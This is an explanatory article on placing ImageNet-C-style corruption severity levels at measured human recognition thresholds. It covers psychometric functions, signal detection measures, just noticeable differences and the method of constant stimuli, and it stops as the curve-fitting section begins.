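# Setting image corruption levels by measured human thresholds

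## How ImageNet-C sets its corruption levels, and what a human threshold is

A corruption benchmark measures how well an image classifier copes with damaged photographs. Its makers take clean, labelled test images, add noise, blur, fog or compression artefacts by computer, and count the classifier's mistakes. They also have to decide how much damage to add, usually in numbered steps from mild to severe. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's responses depend on the physical properties of what they see or hear, has procedures for finding the amount of noise or blur at which people still reach a stated accuracy. A benchmark designer could use such measurements to place the steps, but would have to test people first.

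ImageNet-C is the usual template for these benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They built it from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

### The benchmark and its score

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 3.75 million test images. Where they could, they also varied the corruption within a level, so that no two images share the same fog cloud, for example. They ask researchers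 not to train networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles new ones.

Corruption strength is the physical parameter, such as the standard deviation (SD) of the added noise. A severity level is a number from 1 to 5, and the benchmark assigns a strength to each level.

To score a classifier $f$ on a corruption type $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates $E^{f}_{s,c}$ over the five levels $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

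$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7 overall, with 80 on Gaussian noise and 57 on brightness.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error because the corruption types differ in difficulty. Fog, they note, often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does. They add that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, in which case the corruption error is the average error over the five levels. AlexNet's error thus serves as a unit of difficulty for each type, but it doesn't adjust the spacing of the levels within a type. The ratio of sums is a weighted average of the five ratios $E^{f}_{s,c}/E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}$,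 with weights proportional to AlexNet's error at each level, so the levels where AlexNet's error is highest count most.

The strength chosen for level 5 can decide which of two networks has the lower corruption error. Suppose network A makes errors of 30, 40, 60, 80 and 95% at the five levels of some corruption, and network B makes errors of 40, 48, 58, 70 and 82%. The sums are 305 and 298, so B has the lower corruption error. Without level 5, the sums are 210 and 216, so A does. Dividing by AlexNet's error doesn't change either order, because the divisor is the same for both networks.

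### The strengths behind the five levels

The strengths are in the code that the authors released. YAMLE, a Python library, carries an adapted copy with separate settings for small and full-size images. For full-size images it has these values for Gaussian noise and defocus blur (the logarithms are added here):

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, SD (pixel values from 0 to 1) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
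| log10 of the SD | −1.10 | −0.92 | −0.74 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Defocus blur, disk radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| log10 of the radius | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The noise values look deliberate, since each is 1.5 times the one before or slightly less. The blur radii grow less evenly, by a third, a half, a third and then a quarter. At level 5, the blur spreads a single point of light into a disk about 20 pixels wide, in an image that is typically 224 pixels across.

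For images 64 pixels wide, the noise SDs in YAMLE are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, so the most severe level for small images has the same SD as the middle level for large ones. This is sensible if small images are harder to recognise to begin with, but the same severity level can then mean different amounts of noise, even within one family of benchmarks.

Some corruptions don't have a single strength. Snow takes seven parameters, including the density of the flakes, their enlargement factor, and the length of the streaks. The enlargement factor runs 3, 2, 4, 4.5, 2.5 over the five levels, which suggests that somebody tried combinations until the pictures looked right. Anyone who wants a threshold for snow must first choose one path through the seven parameters and then measure along it. Gaussian noise is much more convenient, so it serves as the example from here on.

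Hendrycks and Dietterich write very little about how they chose the corruption strengths. They say they use five levels because corruptions occur at "varying intensities" in the world. The sections on the benchmark's design and metrics contain no rule for choosing the strengths and no test in which people looked at the corrupted images.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* does refer to human vision, though. Its introduction says that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, and a later passage notes how easily people deal with new Instagram filters. The related-work section cites 2017 experiments in which other researchers compared people with networks on noisy, blurred or distorted images. The paper also reports a second score, the relative mCE, which subtracts a network's clean error before the division to measure how much the network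 declines under corruption. Many later networks did worse than AlexNet on this score, and the paper concludes that "superhuman" classifiers are "decidedly subhuman". That may well have been true in 2019, but these scores compare networks with AlexNet, and a comparison with people would need human error rates at the same corruption levels.

### What a level number does not tell

The first consequence appears when several groups write code for a corruption under the same name. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran corruption functions from different sources on COCO, a standard set of photographs for object detection, and measured how much the image differed from the clean original at each level. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel and drops by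 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold. They compared two functions named "Gaussian Blur", one from the ImageNet-C code, where it is an extra outside the 15 main types, and one that goes with ARNIQA, a model for judging image quality.

| PSNR of "Gaussian Blur" in dB, by severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C code | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
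| ARNIQA code | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

A value of 50 dB means the image has barely changed or not changed at all. So level 1 visibly damages the image in ImageNet-C but does almost nothing in ARNIQA, whose level 3 matches ImageNet-C's level 1. A detector that "withstands blur up to level 3" has passed quite different tests depending on which library's blur was used. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap to purpose, since ImageNet-C's functions are stress tests for machines, while image-quality researchers space their levels to suit the changes people perceive.

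The steps are uneven within ImageNet-C too. In the table, the PSNR of its blur falls by 3.3 dB between levels 1 and 2 but by only 0.9 dB between levels 3 and 4. For elastic distortion, PSNR rises from 12.8 dB at level 2 to 18.7 dB at level 3, so the supposedly more severe image is closer to the original. PSNR is poorly suited to shifted pixels, since a slight displacement that nobody would notice can lower it by many decibels. But LPIPS, a learned measure meant to track perceived difference, also puts level 3 closer to the original, at 0.21 compared with 0.51 for level 2.

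The same measurements allow a check on the noise values given earlier. Noise with an SD of 0.08 should produce a PSNR of 21.9 dB, and Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 dB. For an SD of 0.38, the expected PSNR is 8.4 dB, and they measured 10.6 dB. The measured value is higher at this level, level 5, because the code clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1, which leaves the typical error in the finished image closer to 0.29 than 0.38. In what follows, corruption strength means the nominal parameter, before clipping.

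None of this shows how hard an image is to recognise, and Becker and colleagues say explicitly that they do not offer their measures as a stand-in for difficulty. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) supports their caution. It tested systems that look for missing people in drone photographs, under nine simulated disaster conditions at three severities each. At the highest severity, smoke and dust had almost equal contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489 on the measure used), but one detector, YOLOv11, found 39% of the people through the smoke and 6% through the dust.

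Vinaykumar and Kamasani set their levels more carefully than most. For eight of the nine conditions, they named an image statistic, such as mean brightness or contrast, and checked on 20 images that its average moved in the right direction from each level to the next. For low light, they also give the loss of exposure as 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 photographic stops. These measurements make the order of the levels testable. They still used judgement to decide how severe each level should be, and they say that they chose the levels "to span mild to severe" and did not fit them to measurements from real incidents.

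That judgement affects how to interpret their most striking result. At the darkest level, all three detectors found nobody in either set of photographs. We can't tell from the number of stops whether a person studying the same frames could still pick out the casualties. If so, this is a serious failure of the detectors, but if not, the frames have lost the information and a better detector would not help much.

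Researchers who use ImageNet-C for other purposes face the same question. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) used its corruptions to test methods for removing an unwanted feature, such as the trace of noise, from a vision model's internal representation of an image. It left out level 5 because that level "often obscures the target object" and makes classification impractical. It supports this with a page of example images and a chart in which the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used vision model, falls furthest at level 5. The chart doesn't show that the object is obscured, because a model's accuracy could fall that much whether or not people could still see the object. The example images are better evidence, but there are only a handful, and the researchers judged them by eye. They also made one judgement for all corruption types, although level 5 brightness and level 5 Gaussian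 noise might differ in how much they obscure the object.

Zaigrajew and colleagues may be right about most of level 5. If AlexNet's errors are highest at that level, as one would expect, the level gets at least a fifth of the weight in the mCE. Their claim therefore matters a good deal, and an experiment could check it fairly directly.

### Trials, criteria and thresholds

The experiment would go roughly like this. In each trial, the observer, the person whose vision the experimenter wants to measure, sees one photograph on a screen, such as a dog with Gaussian noise over it. The photograph disappears, and the observer picks one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The experimenter runs many trials at different noise strengths and records the share of correct answers at each. The experiment uses 16 categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000 because searching through 1,000 names after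 every picture would be impractical.

The task is a forced choice, which means the observer has to choose a category even after seeing only speckle. If observers could answer "can't tell", a cautious person would give up at a noise strength where a bolder one would still guess, and the experiment would measure caution as well as eyesight. A forced choice also has a known accuracy for pure guessing. If all 16 categories appear equally often, an observer who sees nothing is right on 1 trial in 16 on average, even if they guess some categories more than others.

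Accuracy slides down as the noise grows; there is no strength at which recognition switches off. To get a single number out of the slide, the experimenter fixes a criterion, such as 50% correct, and looks for the strength at which accuracy passes through it. That strength is the threshold. (The criterion could also concern something other than naming objects, for instance whether the observer notices any change in the image.)

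Thresholds are useful for a benchmark because they put different corruptions on one scale. One can find the noise SD and the blur radius at which the same people name the same kinds of object half the time, even though there is no sensible way to equate an SD with a radius in pixels directly. Dividing by AlexNet's error is similar, with a network in place of the human observer, but it rescales the scores after the levels have been chosen, whereas a designer could use thresholds to choose the levels.

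### The psychometric function

The curve that relates the probability of a correct response to the strength of the stimulus is the psychometric function. By convention it rises from left to right, so for corruptions it helps to work with signal strength, which goes up as the damage goes down. Write $\sigma$ for the noise SD and let

$$x = -\log_{10}\sigma$$

The logarithm turns equal ratios of noise into equal steps, and the minus sign makes accuracy rise with $x$. A clean image, with $\sigma = 0$, lies infinitely far to the right. The function is then

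$$p(x) = g + (1 - g - l)\,F(x), \qquad F(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian, the S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. It has a midpoint $m$, where $F$ is one half, and a spread $s$, the standard deviation of the Gaussian. A large spread means a shallow slope.

The other two parameters set the curve's floor and ceiling. The guess rate $g$ is the probability of a correct answer when the observer can see nothing, and the lapse rate $l$ is the probability of an error unrelated to the corruption, such as a slip of the finger, a moment's inattention or a photograph with the wrong label. The formula follows if we read $F(x)$ as the share of trials on which enough of the object survives for the observer to recognise it. On those trials the observer is right with probability $1 - l$. On the rest the observer guesses and is right with probability $g$.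 The overall probability of a correct answer is therefore $(1 - l)F(x) + g\,(1 - F(x))$, which rearranges to the expression above.

A numerical example will be useful for comparing procedures later. The numbers are invented, and nobody should take them as a measurement of human vision. Take Gaussian noise in the 16-way task, with a midpoint at a log10 noise SD of −0.50 (so $m = 0.50$, which corresponds to an SD of about 0.32), a spread of $s = 0.335$, a guess rate of $g = 1/16$ and a lapse rate of $l = 0.05$. The curve predicts the following:

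| Noise SD | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength $x$ | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Predicted accuracy | 89% | 70% | 51% | 31% | 12% |

This observer would reach only 95% even on clean images, because of the lapses. The slope is fairly gentle: one spread on the log scale is a factor of 2.2 in noise, and accuracy falls from 81% to 20% only when the noise becomes more than four times as strong.

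To read a threshold off the curve, one solves $p(x) = c$ for the chosen criterion $c$:

$$x_c = m + s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c - g}{1 - g - l}\right), \qquad \sigma_c = 10^{-x_c}$$

With $c = 0.5$ the fraction is 0.493, so the threshold, $x_c = 0.494$ (a noise SD of 0.32), is very close to the midpoint, where $F$ is one half. The two can differ because accuracy at the midpoint depends on the guess and lapse rates. In a task with two alternatives and no lapses, for example, midpoint accuracy would be 75%. The 50% criterion is also a choice. Setting $c = 0.75$ in the 16-way task would give a noise SD of 0.18 for the same observer and curve.

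## Choosing which human performance to hold fixed

Before measuring a threshold, the designer has to decide which human performance it should mark. It could be the point where people can almost notice the corruption, a point where they see it plainly but still name objects as well as they do in clean photographs, or the point where they get a stated share of answers right, as in the 50% example above. The amount of noise differs greatly among these, and a classifier's failure means something different at each.

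### Just noticing the corruption

The obvious way to measure detection is to show people a photograph and ask whether it looks damaged. But the answers would then reflect caution as well as eyesight, just as a "can't tell" option would in the 16-way task. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates the two. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, each trial leaves the observer with an impression of some strength. Suppose that for clean photographs this strength follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and SD 1, and that for corrupted photographs the mean rises to $d'$ ("d-prime") while the SD stays the same. The observer says yes whenever the impression exceeds a private cut-off $k$. The hit rate $H$ (yes to a corrupted photograph) and the false-alarm rate $F_a$ (yes to a clean one) are then

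$$H = \Phi(d' - k), \qquad F_a = \Phi(-k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F_a)$$

In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, $d'$ is 2 and the cut-off is 0.5, which gives 93% hits and 31% false alarms. With the same $d'$ and a cut-off of 1.5, the observer would have 69% hits and 7% false alarms. Suppose an experimenter ignores the false alarms and defines the threshold as the corruption strength at which the observer says yes half the time. By the first formula, the threshold is then where $d' = k$. Even if two observers see equally well, the bold one with the cut-off of 0.5 reaches the threshold when $d'$ is 0.5, while the cautious one with the cut-off of 1.5 reaches it only when $d'$ is 1.5.

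Calculating $d'$ removes the bias if the two Gaussians have the same SD. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption suspect for some tasks, and yes/no answers alone can't test it. A simpler remedy is two-alternative forced choice, in which the observer sees the clean and corrupted versions together and says which one is corrupted. The observer picks whichever leaves the stronger impression of damage. The difference between the two impressions has mean $d'$ and SD $\sqrt{2}$, so the probability of a correct answer is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, and 75% correct corresponds to a $d'$ of 0.95. Some people may still favour the left-hand picture, but the experimenter can put the corrupted version on each side equally often.

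Engineers who compress images have measured detection for years to learn how small a file can get before anyone notices. They call the threshold the just noticeable difference (JND). *JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and gives the common definition, the lowest distortion that observers have a 50% chance of perceiving. *Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses forced-choice comparisons and defines one JND as the difference at which 75% of the votes go to the better image. The two figures agree if people notice the difference on half the trials and guess on the rest, since half of those guesses are right.

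Much of this research nevertheless used yes/no answers. In *VideoSet* (2017), a collection of compressed videos, observers watched two clips in turn and said whether they differed noticeably. The search for the JND began at compression setting 25 of 51. With ordinary bisection, a hesitant "yes" there would have permanently ruled out every setting above 25. *VideoSet* therefore discarded only the top quarter of the range after a "yes", so that later answers could correct a mistake. This doesn't correct for an observer who says yes too readily throughout. That would require trials with two identical clips, to measure how often the observer reports a difference that isn't there.

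The threshold also depends on how the images are shown. In a flicker test, the original and the compressed image alternate in the same place, often eight times a second, so that any difference shows up as flicker. Lin and colleagues found this about twice as sensitive as a side-by-side comparison. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes a forced-choice version in ISO/IEC 29170-2, an international standard for judging whether compression is visually lossless. In that version, observers pick the image that does not flicker. Flicker tests suit a company that wants to promise invisible compression, but they suit a corruption benchmark less well because a classifier never has the original to compare with.

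A severity level at the detection threshold would test whether a classifier's answer changes when people can't see any change in the photograph. Such a failure would be hard to excuse. But the level would be very mild, probably much milder than level 1 noise in ImageNet-C, and it would not make different corruptions equally harmful. For example, people can easily spot a small change in brightness when two images alternate, but the change doesn't stop them from recognizing the object.

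One can also set levels beyond the threshold by counting in JNDs. Jenadeleh and colleagues compressed 70 source images to 20 levels each, at steps of 0.2 JND from 0.2 to 4.0, which is close to the form a corruption benchmark would need. The even spacing is provisional, however, because the JNDs came from ColorVideoVDP, a computational model of visibility, and people have yet to judge the images. The 36 quality measures used to score the images also gave substantially different results for small differences.

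### Recognition that has not measurably suffered

For most uses of a classifier, visible damage is fine as long as the object remains easy to recognise. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) built a test on this idea in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They look for the "human-tolerated range" of corruption, over which people perform as well as they do on clean images, and require a classifier to maintain its own clean-image performance over the same range.

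They express the range as a "visual change" $\Delta_v$ instead of a noise SD or blur radius, because one setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening helps a dark picture and spoils a bright one. The definition uses visual information fidelity (VIF), a computed measure that equals 1 when a picture has lost nothing compared with the original:

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 if VIF exceeds 1, meaning the picture has improved, or if a second measure indicates that the change is invisible.

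About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". Hu and colleagues used eight corruptions, including Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, with 1,000 pairs of original and corrupted images for each. Five people labelled each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then estimated the range for each corruption as follows:

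1. Compute $\Delta_v$ for every pair and sort the pairs into equal intervals between 0 and 1.
2. Smooth the results with a spline, a flexible curve, to reduce the effect of chance and outliers.
3. In each interval, compare accuracy on the corrupted images with accuracy on the originals, using a one-sided binomial test at the 0.05 level. The test asks how often so many errors would occur by chance if each answer were still correct with the original probability.
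4. End the range at the first interval where accuracy has dropped significantly.

The fourth step follows their stated aim rather than their formal rule, which picks the smallest $\Delta_v$ at which the test's probability is *at least* 0.05. That inequality appears reversed if the probability is an ordinary p-value. They estimate a second range from how often people give the corrupted image the same label as the original, whether or not the label is right.

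The accuracy-based range ended at a $\Delta_v$ of 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter. ImageNet-C's images don't reach the end of the range for noise, blur and frost, but they go past it for brightness. This suggests that people recognised cars under level 5 noise about as well as in clean photographs, which seems to conflict with the claim by Zaigrajew and colleagues that level 5 often obscures the object. Both could be right, because telling a car from everything else is an easy task, and people may be able to infer the answer from a stretch of road when the car itself is hard to make out.

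A more basic difficulty is that a non-significant drop is not the same as no drop. With few responses, even a large loss of accuracy can escape the test, and with enough responses a trivial loss becomes significant. The invented observer from the running example shows how much this matters. That observer gets 95% right on clean images, and any noise at all lowers the figure slightly. The middle columns of this table give the highest accuracy that differs significantly from 95%, and the noise SD at which the observer's true accuracy is that low. (The calculation treats the 95% as known exactly.)

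| Responses per interval | Highest accuracy significantly below 95% | Noise SD there | Noise SD up to which a 5-point margin holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.0% | 0.09 | none |
| 1,000 | 93.7% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The human-tolerated range shrinks by more than half as the experiment grows, and with unlimited data it would shrink to nothing. An experiment with few participants would therefore produce the most demanding benchmark. Hu and colleagues found that their curves hardly changed when they used random subsets of 60% of the images. But subsets that size share many images with each other and with the full set, and the check compared the fitted curves, not the points at which a drop became significant.

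The last column shows the result of using an equivalence margin. The experimenter decides in advance how large a drop counts as negligible, say 5 percentage points, and extends the range only as far as the data rule out a larger drop at the same 0.05 level. With 100 responses, the observer would need to get at least 96% correct, which is better than their average on clean images, so no noise level passes. With more data, the range grows towards a limit at an SD of 0.093, where true accuracy is exactly 90%. Under this method, too little data makes the range too short, which is the safer mistake.

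A margin answers the objection about sample size, but the designer still has to choose how large it is. With a margin of 2 points instead of 5, the range would end at an SD of 0.067. Choosing a margin therefore amounts to choosing an accuracy just below the ceiling, where the curve is nearly flat and the threshold is hard to estimate precisely. An error of one percentage point in measured accuracy shifts the estimated noise SD by about 8% at 90% correct, but by only about 2% near the midpoint.

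A margin would also make the comparison with machines fairer. Hu and colleagues extend the human range until the data show a drop in accuracy, but they pass a network only if the data rule out any drop with 95% confidence, so a network whose accuracy had not changed would usually fail. None of their 13 networks met the requirements. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 fell short with 99.08% correct instead of 99.53%. That is a very small gap for calling a network unreliable, though there were larger gaps on the small CIFAR-10 images.

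With a sensible margin, the highest corruption level that leaves human performance unimpaired would be a good place to set a requirement. People lose almost no performance at that level, so missing information can't explain a much larger loss by a classifier.

### Recognition at a stated accuracy

Further down the curve, people make many mistakes. A corruption level set there shows how a classifier compares with people on images that are hard for both, and a wrong answer is not in itself a defect. If people get 50% right and a classifier gets 20%, the classifier is failing to use information in the images that people can use.

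The 16-way task from the previous section measures this. "Half right" can mean several things, however. One can take 50% of the raw answers, or the point halfway between the floor (the guess rate) and the ceiling (1 minus the lapse rate). Researchers who fit a Weibull function, another S-shaped curve, often take its scale parameter $\alpha$ as the threshold. With the signal strength $t$ on an ordinary scale, the function is

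$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

At $t = \alpha$ this equals $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, whatever the value of $\beta$, which controls the steepness. The threshold therefore lies 63% of the way from floor to ceiling. For the invented observer, the three conventions give these results:

| Criterion | Accuracy | Noise SD at threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of raw answers | 50.0% | 0.321 |
| Halfway from floor to ceiling | 50.6% | 0.316 |
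| $1 - 1/e$ of the way up | 62% | 0.244 |

The raw and halfway criteria nearly coincide, as before, but the Weibull convention sets the noise about a quarter lower. Anyone comparing thresholds from two published studies therefore has to check which criterion each study used. Adaptive procedures may add other percentages, since each staircase rule converges on its own.

### The number of possible answers

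Fifty per cent correct is a respectable score with 1,000 categories and worthless with two. The $d'$ measure can put a number on the difference. Suppose each of $M$ categories leaves an impression of some strength, with mean $d'$ for the right one and 0 for the others, and the observer names the strongest. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the probability of a correct answer as

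$$P_M = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard Gaussian. The first factor is the density for the right category's impression having strength $x$, and the second is the probability that all the other $M - 1$ impressions are weaker. Green and Dai also found a simple approximation, accurate to a quarter of a percentage point, from which the following figures come:

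| Possible answers | $d'$ needed for 50% correct | Accuracy when $d'$ is 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.73 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8% |

An observer who is right half the time with 16 categories would be right only 8% of the time with 1,000, even though they see equally well. The signal required also varies if the threshold is set halfway between chance and the ceiling. Without lapses, the halfway points for 2, 16 and 1,000 categories are 75%, 53% and 50% correct, which require a $d'$ of 0.95, 1.82 and 3.24. *ASTEROID*, a study of a tablet test for depth vision, had to correct the thresholds when comparing its four-way task with an earlier two-way one, because 75% correct takes more signal with four choices.

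The figures for 1,000 answers are only a rough guide for ImageNet. The formula assumes that the impressions are independent, that the observer doesn't favour particular answers, and that all wrong answers are equally tempting. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, which are easily confused with one another. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how people recognise simplified sounds, used a version of $d'$ that corrects for favoured answers. This correction may matter more for networks than for people. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found that under strong noise AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time, while people still spread their answers over all 16 categories.

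The safest course is to give people and classifiers the same choices. Geirhos and colleagues did this by grouping ImageNet's fine-grained classes into 16 everyday categories. They ignored a network's scores for classes outside these categories and took the category of the highest remaining score as its answer. A designer who sets corruption levels with a 16-way human task should score classifiers the same way, at least when comparing them with people. The "car or not" thresholds of Hu and colleagues would need new measurements before they could be used in a benchmark with many classes.

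### What people score on clean images

A criterion also depends on the ceiling, which can be surprisingly low. In the noise experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, five observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. They were right 80.5% of the time on images without added noise.

Part of the reason is that these "clean" images were greyscale with contrast reduced to 30%. Geirhos and colleagues lowered the contrast so that pixel values would lie between 0.35 and 0.65, which let them add noise of up to 0.35 in either direction without clipping. In a separate experiment with full-contrast greyscale images, people scored between 91 and 94%. Other errors have nothing to do with contrast. Observers failed to click in time on 1.2% of all trials, and they mistook 12% of the cats for dogs even in full colour.

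With a floor of 6.25% and a ceiling of 80.5%, the halfway point is 43.4% correct. The raw 50% criterion lies 59% of the way from floor to ceiling, and a 75% criterion lies 93% of the way. Observers still scored 75.1% with uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, so a 75% threshold here would mark a loss of only about 5 points. With the full-contrast ceiling, the same criterion would mark a loss of 16 points or more. An 85% criterion would have no threshold here because it is above the 80.5% ceiling.

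Designers should therefore measure accuracy on clean images with the same people, timing and preparation, and state the criterion as a share of the distance from floor to ceiling. They should also report the raw accuracy, because rescaling can hide a poor experiment. If people get only 80% right on clean images because the display time is too short, the threshold reflects hurried viewing. Designers also cannot apply the noise strengths of Geirhos and colleagues directly to ordinary photographs, because the object there would have more than three times the contrast against the same noise.

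Accuracy on clean images matters for classifiers as well. VGG-16, the best of the three networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, scored 89.9% without noise, above the human observers, but 44.0% at a noise width of 0.1, far below them. Human accuracy fell to 45.6% at a width of 0.35, while the three networks fell to a similar accuracy at widths of 0.06 to 0.10. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their sensitivity to noise is weak evidence about current ones. Matching accuracy between people and networks is still useful because it expresses a gap in accuracy as a ratio of noise strengths.

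### Two corruptions that match at only one point

Suppose a designer has found the noise SD and the blur radius at which human performance is halfway from floor to ceiling. The two corruptions are equally hard at that point, but not necessarily anywhere else. For example, the noise curve from the running example has a spread of 0.335. An invented blur curve with the same floor and ceiling but a spread of 0.15 on the log scale is much steeper.

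| Corruption strength | Half the threshold | At the threshold | Twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with noise | 79% | 51% | 23% |
| Accuracy with blur | 93% | 51% | 8% |

Halving the strength makes blur almost harmless, while noise still lowers people's accuracy by 16 points compared with clean images. Doubling it brings people close to guessing with blur but not with noise. A benchmark that placed its levels at fixed multiples of the threshold would therefore make blur easier than noise at the mild end and harder at the severe end. The match also depends on the criterion. Moving from the halfway point to 75% correct requires dividing the noise SD by 1.8 but the blur radius by only 1.3. To match the corruptions at several levels, a designer needs thresholds at several accuracies, which in practice means estimating each curve's slope as well as its midpoint.

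## The method of constant stimuli and fitting the psychometric function

To estimate both the midpoint and the slope of a curve, an experimenter has to measure people's accuracy at several corruption strengths. The most direct way is the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter chooses a few strengths in advance, tests each one many times, and fits a psychometric function to the results. "Constant" means that the observer's answers don't affect which strengths come next. Adaptive procedures can find a single threshold in fewer trials, as Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, but they rely on the same curve, which is easier to understand when the strengths are fixed.

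### From the pilot to the counts

The experimenter first runs a pilot to find roughly where accuracy starts to drop and where it reaches the guess rate. The pilot uses one or two people, with perhaps ten trials at each of several widely spaced strengths. Suppose that for the Gaussian noise in the running example, most of the drop lies between SDs of about 0.08 and 0.8.

The experimenter next chooses five to nine strengths that cover this range. Six noise SDs are enough here, each 1.58 times the one before, which makes equal steps of 0.2 on the log10 scale. Photographs without noise make a seventh condition. At 40 trials per condition, the experiment needs 280 photographs, drawn about equally from the 16 categories. The experimenter assigns each photograph to a condition at random. No photograph should appear twice, because an observer who has recognised a particular dog under light noise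 may remember it under heavy noise.

Then the experimenter shuffles the trials. If all the heavy noise came at the end, tired observers would do worse there, and the curve would look steeper than it is. In an older tradition, experimenters show all the trials of one strength together, which gives lower and more stable thresholds in experienced observers. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, simulated observers whose performance drifts or depends on the previous trial. They got more trustworthy error bars with mixed strengths and recommend shuffling. Shuffling is probably also right for a benchmark, whose observers will mostly be beginners.

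Fitting a curve for each person takes more trials per person at each strength than fitting one curve for the group. *Look at That Distractor* (Zou, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied how far virtual reality can stretch or shrink a user's steps before the user notices. It used 11 strengths in shuffled order, with five trials per strength in each of three conditions. With five trials, one person's score at each strength can only be a multiple of 20%, so a single person's curve is very rough. Pooling the 26 participants gives 130 trials per strength in each condition and a much smoother curve, but that curve describes the group rather than any one person.

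### Requirements on the strength axis

The method assumes that recognition never gets easier as the corruption gets stronger. Noise meets this condition, but brightening does not, because it at first makes a dark photograph easier to recognise. Average accuracy over many photographs might still fall smoothly, but it would combine photographs that had improved with others that had got worse, so its slope would not describe either group. The experimenter could equalise the exposure of all photographs first, or measure strength by its effect on each image, as Hu and colleagues do with their measure of visual change. The second option would require the benchmark to use a different brightness setting for each photograph.

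For a corruption with several parameters, such as snow, the designer also has to check that each step along the chosen path through the parameter settings makes the images harder. The elastic distortion levels in ImageNet-C would be a poor path because level 3 changes the image less than level 2.

The strengths must also cover a wide enough range that accuracy is near its ceiling at some and well below the criterion at others. For a mild corruption, this may be impossible. If people still name 70% of the objects at the strongest setting the software allows, the tested range contains no 50% threshold. Fitting a curve will still produce an estimate, because the formula extends beyond the data, but that estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The data support only the conclusion that the threshold, if there is one, lies above the strongest setting tested.

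Finally, the strengths must be spaced closely enough. If accuracy is at the ceiling at one strength and at the floor at the next, the data show only that the threshold lies between them, and give only a lower limit on the curve's steepness. Usually the experimenter can add strengths in the gap, but JPEG quality comes in whole numbers. In the common libjpeg software, a quality setting $q$ below 50 multiplies the compression's rounding steps by $50/q$ (up to a cap). Lowering $q$ from 10 to 9 makes the rounding 11% coarser, from 3 to 2 makes it 50% coarser, and from 2 to 1 makes it twice as coarse. A threshold between 2 and 3 can't be located more precisely than that, but the benchmark has less need for a precise value because it has to use a whole number too.

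### Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood

Suppose that the observer from the running example has completed the 280 trials, with these results. The counts are invented, like the observer.

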